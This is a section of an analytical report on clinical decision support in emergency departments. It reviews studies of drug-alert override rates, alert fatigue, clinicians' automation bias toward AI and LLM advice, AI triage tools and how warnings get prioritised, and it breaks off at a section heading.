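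Pooled estimates of how often clinicians override drug-drug interaction alerts differ. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) gives a rate of 79.8%, while *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) gives 90%, and each figure lies outside the other's confidence interval. The difference is unsurprising because the underlying studies vary so much in their software and definitions of an override, and an ED would learn little from either average.

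Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Most overrides of allergy alerts were judged appropriate (63.4% to 100%). The range was 27% to 87.5% for alerts about kidney function and 14.3% to 57% for alerts about drugs that are risky in old age, so in some hospitals most overrides of these alerts were judged inappropriate.

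For drug interactions, the range was 0% to 95%. The zero appears to come from only 15 overrides in one intensive care study, according to the count in Villa Zapata and colleagues' table. Reviewers within the same study usually agreed closely, so most of the spread must come from differences between studies in the alerts, patients and criteria for a justified override.

Only one of the 23 studies, from a Korean hospital, reported ED results separately. Physicians there overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the ED and 57% on general wards. Poly and colleagues also list the overrides as 59.6% appropriate in the ED and 40.4% on the wards, but these figures add up to 100%, so they may be two parts of one total rather than separate rates.

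An American ED had a similar override rate. Genco, Forster and colleagues examined the alerts physicians saw when prescribing opioids (*Clinically Inconsequential Alerts*, 2015). According to Healthcare Innovation's *Study* (2015), physicians overrode 96.3% of the opioid alerts, and 98.9% of the alerts were not connected with any actual or averted harm. Fourteen of the 4,581 patients had a harmful drug reaction, and the software could not have prevented any of these.

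### The argument from alert fatigue

Many researchers attribute high override rates to alert fatigue. They argue that clinicians respond less to prompts because of repeated exposure to them.

1. Clinicians see many prompts.
2. Most of the prompts are irrelevant.
3. The more prompts clinicians see, the less they respond to each one.
4. Clinicians therefore miss true warnings, and patients come to harm.

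Clinicians see many prompts relative to the time they have to check them. The Seoul software issued about one drug alert per visit, so a physician who sees 18 patients in a shift would get about 18 alerts. The physician in the earlier worked example had time for only ten proper checks, and she would also get sepsis prompts, scan flags and draft notes.

Most prompts are irrelevant in the two EDs where researchers checked, but the poor record on kidney function and old age shows that this does not hold for every kind of alert. Irrelevant alerts often come from bad data rather than bad rules. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) describes patients whose records listed a penicillin problem although a skin test had been negative. Of the 55 who returned to the hospital within a year, staff had again recorded 20 as allergic without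 good reason. Each of those entries will keep producing false warnings until someone deletes it.

Clinicians do override some true warnings, including 15 alerts in Seoul, and these mistakes seem to harm patients. In a study that Villa Zapata and colleagues cite, harmful drug events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. All five studies in Poly and colleagues' review that looked for such harm found more of it after inappropriate overrides. Hindsight may explain some of that gap, if reviewers already knew that a patient had been harmed when they judged the override. Légat and colleagues found one study of harm after allergy overrides, in which such harm was rare.

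Clinicians can fail to respond properly to a warning for reasons other than fatigue. A physician may read an alert about kidney function with full attention and still underestimate the risk. To blame fatigue, one has to show that she would have responded properly if she had seen fewer alerts beforehand, which depends on the claim that seeing more alerts makes clinicians less responsive.

### Three reasons why response might fall

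Exposure to many prompts could make clinicians less responsive for at least three reasons. With desensitization, a prompt loses its effect because clinicians have seen it so often. With overload, so much arrives at once that they cannot sort the important items from the rest. With rational discounting, they spend less time on a source because they have learned that it is usually wrong.

Discounting can be a sensible policy. Reading a prompt is worthwhile if

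*p × B > c*

where *p* is the chance that the prompt is relevant, *B* is the benefit of catching a relevant one, and *c* is the cost of reading it. Take the 7.3% relevance of the Seoul sample and measure everything in minutes of the physician's time. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, it is worthwhile only if a relevant alert is worth more than about 20 minutes. A duplicate order for a stomach tablet probably isn't. A serious bleed obviously is, which means that discounting can't justify ignoring a warning about warfarin merely because most of the hospital's alerts are wrong.

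Each explanation suggests a different remedy. A hospital could reduce desensitization by changing how prompts look, and overload by sending fewer at a time. Neither change would help much with discounting, because physicians who discount prompts will start to respond only when the prompts become more accurate.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to distinguish desensitization from overload as causes of alert fatigue. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received about 1.3 million reminders (for vaccines, screening tests and the like) and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. If desensitization were the cause, clinicians should respond to a new reminder often at first and then less and less. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern. It was for flu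 shots, which patients are more likely to have had elsewhere as the season goes on.

This is evidence against desensitization, though not very strong. Six reminders is a small number, and these clinicians were already getting more than 4,000 a year, so they may have lost interest in reminders long before the new ones appeared.

For each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit, on average, they were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82). This is a relative fall, for example from accepting 20% of reminders to accepting 14%. The estimate comes from comparing clinicians with different averages, so it does not prove that adding a reminder to a particular visit would make the same clinician neglect the others.

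The 30% fall also applies only to reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance could hardly fall further. The estimated rate ratio for each extra drug alert per visit was 1.39, with an interval from 0.44 to 4.39, which is compatible with a large fall or rise.

A fixed amount of attention would explain much of the fall in the acceptance rate for reminders. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If she accepts 20% of them, she acts on 0.64 per visit. A colleague who receives 4.2 and accepts 14% acts on 0.59, slightly fewer despite the extra reminder. This is consistent with both clinicians having time to act on about the same number, however many they received.

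Clinicians with more patients or more visits per year were no less likely to accept reminders or drug alerts, which is evidence against the simple idea that busier clinicians accept fewer prompts. Patients per year is a crude measure of workload, though, since someone who works one day a week can see few patients per year and still be rushed all day.

The results on repeated reminders are consistent with discounting. Over a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and a repeat seldom contains anything new. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of acceptance. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats, compared with 58.4% for those who had accepted it the first time. The high rate after a first override could reflect considered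 decisions that clinicians saw no reason to revisit, or the habits of clinicians who override everything.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports on pharmacogenomic alerts, which warn that a patient's genes affect how a painkiller works. Clinicians overrode the alerts more often when the patient had taken the drug before, and accepted them more often when the last prescription was over 409 days old. A physician who knows that a patient did well on a drug last month has better information than the alert contains.

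Two later studies give more support to an effect of past exposure. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) studied responses to a single depression alert across 55,649 visits to outpatient clinics in California. Physicians who had seen the most non-drug alerts in the previous 90 days had 0.38 times the odds of responding, compared with those who had seen the fewest. If the group with the fewest alerts responded 38% of the time, the group with the most would respond about 19% of the time. Competing alerts in the same visit had a weaker effect, with three or more reducing the odds of a response to 0.78 times the odds with none.

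In June 2019, the clinics doubled the average number of competing alerts. Response to the depression alert then declined gradually over many months, which looks more like learning or habituation than overload. But physicians who see more patients also see more alerts, so the number of past alerts partly reflects workload. The study also can't show whether physicians stopped noticing the alert or had learned that alerts in general were not worth their time.

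*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) examined 2.7 million alerts from every department of the Seoul hospital, about 4% of them from the ED. The override rate began to rise after the software had been in use for a year, and it averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts. This pattern fits desensitization, except that there is no obvious reason for the effect to take a year to appear. The pattern would be the same if doctors had learned which alerts they could safely ignore.

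Based on these studies, clinicians probably respond less when they receive more prompts, especially repetitive ones. The evidence for desensitization is weak, and discounting would explain most of what researchers have attributed to it. The best evidence comes from clinics with scheduled appointments. An ED has more interruptions and fewer return visits, so overload may matter more there and repeated prompts may matter less.

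### Measuring alert fatigue

Measuring alert fatigue could settle some of this, but researchers have hardly begun to do so. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined how fatigue was identified in 22 systematic reviews of alerts. Only one review had an operational definition, meaning a rule for deciding whether fatigue was present. Most of the others reported the number of alerts, the override rate or the acceptance rate, and just three reported whether overrides were appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found no consistent measure in their 44 studies of interaction alerts.

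The one definition used the number of alerts as a stand-in for alert fatigue. Deleting half of a hospital's alerts would therefore halve fatigue by definition, regardless of how physicians respond to the rest.

The override rate is not a much better test. Suppose the Seoul hospital deleted 200 of the 340 irrelevant alerts that physicians had overridden in Park and colleagues' sample. The override rate would fall from 92.9% to 85.2%, which the hospital could report as progress, even though physicians would still have missed 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. They might do better later with fewer irrelevant alerts on the screen, but the lower override rate would not be evidence that they had.

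Much of the evidence on remedies has this problem. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* also reports on a hospital that removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month and saw no significant change in prescribing. This is good evidence that the deleted alerts had little effect on prescribing, and removing them probably saved time. It does not show that physicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts. If fatigue had been suppressing their response to important alerts, one might have expected prescribing to change.

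Ray and colleagues add that treating the wrong problem can do harm. In a study they describe, clinicians wrongly overrode interaction alerts more often than other types, although these were not the type they overrode most often overall. Fatigue should affect all types about equally, so the clinicians more likely underestimated the danger of interactions in particular. Stating that danger more clearly might help, whereas cutting the number of interaction alerts could remove some that a patient needed.

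By this test, the results from the Seoul ED are mixed. Physicians overrode six of the main alert types between 60% and 66% of the time, about what indiscriminate dismissal would produce, but they heeded allergy and gender alerts noticeably more. The re-orders that Yoo and colleagues did not count could change this pattern in either direction.

Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This is a clear improvement, because a physician who learns to skip only useless alerts would not count as fatigued. But it would take a lot of work, because someone has to judge more than once whether hundreds of responses were appropriate, and Park and colleagues' panel found it hard to agree on such judgments. A hospital that has had drug alerts for 15 years has no baseline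 from before its physicians grew tired of them, although it could still compare responses before and after adding a new program.

Prompts can still be useful despite this. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, nearly all of which reported better prescribing with alerts. Even if physicians override nine alerts in ten, the remaining alerts can lead them to correct a worthwhile number of orders. Fewer studies assessed clinical outcomes; only five of the 44 that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed did so.

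### What predicts a good response

Of the factors that may affect whether clinicians follow a prompt, relevance has the strongest support. Légat and colleagues report that physicians accept allergy warnings more readily when the record lists the exact drug rather than a related one, and when the warning is rare. Physicians in Seoul acted on nearly half of the relevant alerts and almost none of the irrelevant ones. Rules that account for drugs the patient has already tolerated would remove many false warnings, but only if someone keeps the allergy and medication lists accurate.

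Clinicians may dismiss a relevant prompt because it comes at the wrong time. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* describes opening a chart "with a very specific goal" and dismissing a prompt about the patient's resuscitation status. The prompt was accurate, and the clinician might well have dealt with it ten minutes later. The sepsis alert Glauser described, which arrives after the antibiotics, is an extreme case because no response could make it useful. Another participant in the interviews claimed to feel no alert fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, which means the hospital would have scored well on a questionnaire about fatigue despite its poor alerts.

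Clinicians also respond more when more is at stake. Responses differed by triage level in Seoul, and Murad and colleagues found that the odds of a response rose by 5% with each additional point on the depression questionnaire. Hospital clinicians in Boston made a similar point in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, where one called false positives "tolerable" for serious problems. But clinicians respond less when a patient has many illnesses. Murad and colleagues found fewer responses for patients who were older or had more other conditions, and Ancker and colleagues found a similar tendency, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment. Marian's serious bleeding risk should make a response more likely, but she is also 71 and has a fever, a head injury and several other prompts going to the same physician, which probably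 make one less likely.

Acceptance also varies with the recipient's role, though the difference is hard to interpret. In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, but they still accepted only 0.9%, against 0.2% for physicians. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, consider tailoring alerts to clinical roles, for example by sending some to pharmacists. The best recipient seems to be someone who knows the drugs well and has the authority to change the order, which in an ED may not be the resident who entered it.

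Higher acceptance is not a goal in itself, whoever receives the alert. A clinician who accepted all 382 alerts in Park and colleagues' sample would have acted on all 28 relevant ones, but also followed 354 recommendations that did not suit the patient.

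## Accepting wrong outputs

The physicians in Seoul overrode nearly every drug alert, but clinicians also rely too much on software, which is called automation bias. They either follow wrong advice (a commission error) or miss a problem the software did not flag (an omission error).

### An error of each kind

The nurse triaging Marian Doyle could have made a commission error. Suppose that without the software she would have put Marian at level 2, because a patient on warfarin can bleed inside the skull after a minor fall. The software proposes level 3, the nurse accepts it, and Marian waits two hours for a physician.

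The omission error happens a week later, when Marian comes back with another fever. The last note in her chart wrongly states that she has stopped taking warfarin, and somebody has since changed her medication list to match. A different physician orders the antibiotic that her colleague avoided, and the hospital's drug-order check gives no warning. Without the check, this physician would have asked Marian about blood thinners, but she relies on it and doesn't ask.

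An error counts as automation bias only if the software changed what the clinician did. If a nurse would have chosen the same wrong triage level without the software, the mistake is not automation bias, so counting how often clinicians share the software's errors overstates the problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that physicians with an AI assistant gave the same diagnosis as a wrong AI suggestion in 56.9% of cases, but physicians without the assistant gave that diagnosis in 40.4%. The difference was not statistically significant.

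### Why a clinician may trust one tool and ignore another

Suppose 99 of every 100 lines in a scribe program's notes are correct. A physician who signs the notes unread is right to accept 99% of the lines. If she also dismisses every drug alert, and the alerts are like those in Park and colleagues' sample, she is right to dismiss 93% of them. The same reasoning leads her to discount the alerts and trust the notes, so her mistakes will all involve the rare relevant alert or the rare false line.

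The desire to save effort has the same effect. Keeping the order and signing the draft are each the quickest way to clear the screen, so a busy physician may appear to distrust one program and trust the other without having much of an opinion about either.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people monitor highly reliable systems poorly, so clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors that remain.

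*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

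Inexperienced clinicians may also benefit most from good advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) cites a Taiwanese study in which AI helped the most junior readers most. In the paper's own results on collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists improved greatly on subtle cases, so experienced ED physicians can benefit too.

### Experiments with wrong advice

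The mammogram figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so the drop reflects both the loss of correct advice and any harm from the wrong advice. To measure the harm alone, researchers also need to know how clinicians perform without advice.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 457 clinicians who worked on hospital wards, not in EDs. The clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Their baseline accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points.

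The researchers had also trained models to be systematically wrong. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Predictions from the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points from the baseline (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5).

Those models gave only a score for each disease, whereas an LLM can produce a fluent argument for its answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers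 deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), called for subtle errors that a trained doctor should still be able to spot.

Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 28 points. The effect of reading a wrong recommendation may be even larger, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

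This trial had no group without AI. Physicians given flawed recommendations may have scored lower because the errors misled them, or because they had to solve hard cases without the help the other group received. Jabbour and colleagues included a baseline without AI, so their study is better evidence that wrong advice can leave clinicians worse off than no advice, although their software was much simpler.

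Physicians can also improve on bad advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex sepsis cases each. The physicians chose how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A panel of five experts had rated every possible choice in advance. The advice, including its errors, came from a real model that did well on sepsis patients overall but poorly on complicated ones.

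| What the physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the recommendations themselves. They may also have done better than physicians without AI, but that difference was not statistically significant.

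Some of the physicians' behavior still looks like automation bias. Those shown the AI's recommendation chose its exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. But when the recommendation was poor, many chose a similar plan, such as a little more fluid with the same vasopressor decision. These similar plans were optimal far more often than plans that differed more from the AI's.

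Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the patient, but only seven participants wrote that it had. One of them "felt like someone else was watching over me". The physicians took a median of 106 seconds per decision, slightly longer than the 90-second check in the earlier worked example, and had no other patients waiting.

### When the software gives no warning

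Omission errors are harder to study, because researchers have to show that clinicians noticed less than they would have without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) came close to showing this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 clinicians cases of respiratory failure like those in the 2023 study and examined which treatments the clinicians chose. When the AI's prediction was wrong, clinicians' treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when they saw the prediction.

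In place of each wrong prediction, another group saw a message that the model deferred to them. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they left more patients untreated than clinicians without AI did, especially if they had never used AI in practice. Before starting, they had all ticked a box confirming that the model might defer whether or not it predicted that the patient had the condition, but they still seem to have taken a missing prediction as a weak sign that the condition was absent.

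Most ED software gives clinicians more reason to draw that conclusion. When a sepsis tool shows no prompt, it has calculated a low score, which is evidence that sepsis is less likely. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the chance of sepsis was 2% overall but 0.45% among the 886 patients without a flag. A physician is therefore right to worry less about an unflagged patient, but she would be wrong to stop looking at the patient or to feel reassured about something the tool never assessed, such as a lung clot.

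### How often the software is wrong

In these experiments the software was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong, and a share *h* of the wrong ones leads a clinician to abandon a correct answer, then

*harmful acceptances per output = e × h*

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). In 12 of those (0.2% of all readings), the pathologist's reading was wrong because they adopted the AI's error. That is 10% of the AI's errors, although with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 17%. If the AI had been wrong half the time and the pathologists had been just as easily misled, about 5% of their readings would have been wrong for this reason.

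An ED therefore can't treat the 14-point loss in Qazi and colleagues' trial as a forecast. The experiments are more informative about *h*, the chance that a wrong output misleads someone who would otherwise have been right. If AHRQ is correct about vigilance, *h* could rise as errors become rarer. The pathology result is reassuring on this point, but pathologists can see the evidence on the slide, whereas someone checking a draft note like Marian's can't see the evidence in the note.

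### Time pressure

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts judged the images alone and then again at least two weeks later with an estimate from a real AI. In each round, they worked against a ten-second countdown for half of the images. An estimate was correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

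Experts replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 readings (7%), 19 under time pressure from a countdown and 19 without it. The AI also helped them correct 29 wrong judgments. The 38 errors averaged 27.8 percentage points from the true value with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with only 19 cases in each group and errors that varied so much, chance could easily explain the gap. Some of the 38 may also have nothing to do with the AI, since an expert who estimates 24% one week might estimate 27% two weeks later. Nobody had the experts reread the images without AI to measure how often that happens.

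There is stronger evidence that time pressure affected how far experts moved toward the AI's estimate across all the images. Rosbach and colleagues measured this as

*reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)*

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has moved half the way toward the AI and scores 0.5. The average score was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. When the expert and the AI start 40 points apart, that difference equals about 2.4 points of extra movement toward the AI.

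In a later analysis of the same data, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe this movement as anchoring, which means giving too much weight to information because it came first. They found less of it among experts with more years of experience. But they note that moving halfway toward honest, independent advice is generally rational. The experts' average error was lower when they used the AI (12.2 points against 15.3 with the countdown, and 11.7 against 13.6 with no countdown), so relying on it a little more when there was no time to count cells may have been sensible.

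The result applies only partly to the ED. The pathologists faced a countdown and had one output to deal with, while ED staff have a queue of patients, frequent interruptions and many outputs. The pathologists could also see everything they needed in the image. Under pressure, an ED physician might not search for the source data at all, which this experiment could not detect. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study outside medicine in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance. Greater reliance seems more likely in an ED, particularly for outputs that take a search to verify, but this experiment doesn't show how much greater it would be.

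### Triage software at three hospitals

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes TriageGO, an AI triage tool that three EDs in one American health system introduced between May 2021 and April 2023. The tool estimates a patient's risk of critical care (intensive care or death in the hospital), emergency surgery and admission from their age, sex, vital signs, complaint, medical problems and how they arrived. It recommends level 1 or 2 if the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with reasons in plain words, and may choose a different level.

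The original evaluation compared the 180 days before each ED began using the tool with the 180 days after, covering 174,648 visits. Among patients who went on to need critical care, nurses rated 78.8% as high urgency before the tool and 83.1% after. The share they rated too low therefore fell by about a fifth.

They achieved this without putting more people at the top of the queue. Levin and colleagues' figures imply that nurses assigned levels 1 and 2 to about 22,800 patients before the change and 22,700 after it, although total visits rose by 9%. Levels 4 and 5 grew from 23.9% to 35.4% of visits, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other changes, Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 minutes of that fall to the tool.

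A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and this one covers a period when the pandemic was changing who came to EDs. The manufacturer funded the research, and four of the follow-up paper's eight authors work for Danaher Diagnostics or Radiometer, a company in the same group. The result is still among the best evidence that nurses with AI advice can triage real ED patients more accurately.

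The evaluation also grouped nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Those who mostly agreed performed better than the tool would have alone, and those who often disagreed performed worse. A manager might conclude that nurses should agree more often.

Good nurses would agree with a good tool even if they never looked at it, so that conclusion does not follow. Suppose triage were a choice between high and low urgency, and the tool were right for 80% of patients. Without seeing the tool's output, one nurse is right for 90% and another for 60%, and everyone's errors are independent. The better nurse would match the tool for 74% of patients (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and the weaker one for 56%. As in the three EDs, the nurse who agreed more would outperform the tool and the nurse who agreed less would do worse than it, although the tool had influenced neither of them.

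Differences between patients could produce the same pattern. A nurse who usually triages ambulance arrivals may see more confusing cases, and so may disagree with the tool more often and make more mistakes.

A nurse who always agreed with the tool would have the same accuracy as the tool. The nurses who were more accurate than the tool must have gained that advantage on patients where they disagreed with it, so pressing them to agree more often could make them less accurate. The same pressure might well help the less accurate nurses. To find out how the recommendation affects nurses' decisions, a hospital could hide it for a random selection of patients, or record the triage level each nurse would assign before showing it.

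### What a nurse adds to a prediction

Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, did record nurses' own judgments, though about a different question. At six Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, 574 triage nurses predicted whether each patient would be admitted, information that would help the hospital plan its beds. The researchers compared 46,912 of these predictions with those of a model trained on earlier visits, and then combined the two.

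| Prediction | Accuracy | Share of admissions identified | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 52.2% |
| Model, predicting admission at a probability of 30% | 85.4% | 70.8% | 60.6% |
| Model, predicting admission at a probability of 50% | 86.7% | 45.3% | 77.1% |
| Model at 50%, combined with nurses | 86.2% | – | – |
| Nobody is admitted | 80.6% | 0% | – |

The last row, calculated from the study's counts, shows that accuracy means little when fewer than one patient in five is admitted. It is better to compare the nurses with the model at 30%. The model was clearly the better predictor there, since it identified more of the admissions and raised fewer false alarms.

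Adding the nurses' predictions did not improve on the model alone, but the method of combining them was crude. Each prediction counted as a vote, and the combined system predicted admission if more than half of the votes were for admission. If the model and the nurse had one vote each, the system would have predicted admission only when both did, so a nurse could never have corrected the model when it missed an admission.

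Nurses in the study by Nover and colleagues answered only yes or no, so a confident yes counted the same as a guess. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a simple score predicted admissions better than nurses did overall, but nurses did better than the score when they were confident. The earlier study proposed letting nurses overrule the score only when they felt certain. Nover and colleagues could not test this proposal with yes-or-no answers.

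The model also depended on the nurses, because its inputs included the urgency level they assigned and the text of the triage notes. Urgency was one of the three strongest single predictors. If a nurse noticed that a patient was gray and sweating and typed it into the notes, the model could use her observation, so her later vote added little new information. The study therefore shows that a second opinion from the same nurse on mostly the same information adds little, but it does not show how well the model would perform without her input.

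Reviewers can help most when they know something the software doesn't. In Marian's case, this might be that she seems more confused than she did an hour ago, that her daughter has brought a bag of pills, or that she rated her pain as 4 while gripping the bed rail. The software can't use any of this until someone records it. A physician reading Marian's chart in another room doesn't have this information either, so she has to rely on judging the text better than the software does, which the comparisons with o1 and MAI-DxO make doubtful. Whether her review would then do more harm than good depends on how often she and the software are each right when they disagree.

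### Explanations, training and deciding first

Regulators and developers often propose that software should explain its output so that clinicians can spot faulty reasoning. In Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 study, half of the clinicians saw a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used. For some biased predictions, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher with these explanations, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

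LLMs can cite published sources, which should be easier to check than a heatmap. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an LLM's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

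In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. When the physician thought that none of the sources supported the LLM's answer, she kept her own in 23 of 25 cases. When she thought that at least one did, she kept it in only 8 of 23. The apparent support may have persuaded her, or she may have judged the source more generously because the answer had already persuaded her. Either way, the citations did not prevent physicians from giving up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions.

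Explanations seem more useful when they let the clinician see that the output is false. The transcript did this for the physicians who oversaw g-AMIE. A textbook passage about warfarin would not show that Marian still takes it.

All the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken the 20-hour course, yet they were still susceptible to wrong advice. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

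*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial that added warnings to training. In the trial, 72 trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation based on ratings from three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most promising of the remedies, though the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. In effect, the other LLMs did the first check, and their ratings showed physicians where to look. A false recommendation that all three LLMs rated highly would get a green light, and physicians might then trust it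 more than they would with no light.

The remaining proposal is for clinicians to decide before they see the advice. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians diagnosed better in both arrangements than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all committed to an answer first but still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the LLM contradicted.

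Having staff decide before they see the software's answer provides an independent judgment to compare with it and makes disagreements visible. If the hospital records both answers, it can also count how often staff change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's, which its ordinary logs can't show. At triage this would take almost no extra time, because the nurse has to choose a level anyway and the hospital could show her the software's level after she enters her own. For a draft note, deciding first would mean writing the note herself.

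## Choosing which items go on the short list

A physician with time for ten checks in a shift needs a way to choose them. Most hospital warning tools produce a prompt for every output that scores above a set threshold. A short list has a small, fixed number of items, which the software picks by rank. The difference matters most on busy days, when more outputs can pass the threshold but the list stays the same length.

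### Thresholds and ranked lists

The invented sepsis tool in the earlier example flagged 114 of 1,000 patients. At that rate, it would flag about 11 patients on a quiet day, when a department sees 100, and about 23 on a busy day, when it sees 200. Suppose staff have time to check 15 flags on the quiet day and five on the busy one. They would check every flag on the quiet day but only about a fifth on the busy one, probably the five that appeared first.

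A ranked list of five would contain the five highest scores. Its drawback is that a patient's place depends on who else is in the department. A man with the same risk on both days may rank third when the department is quiet and ninth when it is busy, and on the busy day nobody checks his score. A threshold is no fairer to him, since 18 of the 23 flagged patients go unchecked either way.

A fixed-length list can also waste checks. On some days only two outputs are worth examining, but the list still shows ten. A hospital can avoid this by capping the list at ten items and leaving out any that score below a minimum.

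Outputs in an ED also arrive one at a time, so nobody can know in the morning which ten will be the most doubtful of the day. The software can only rank the outputs currently waiting or use a threshold that changes with the workload.

### What a lower threshold costs

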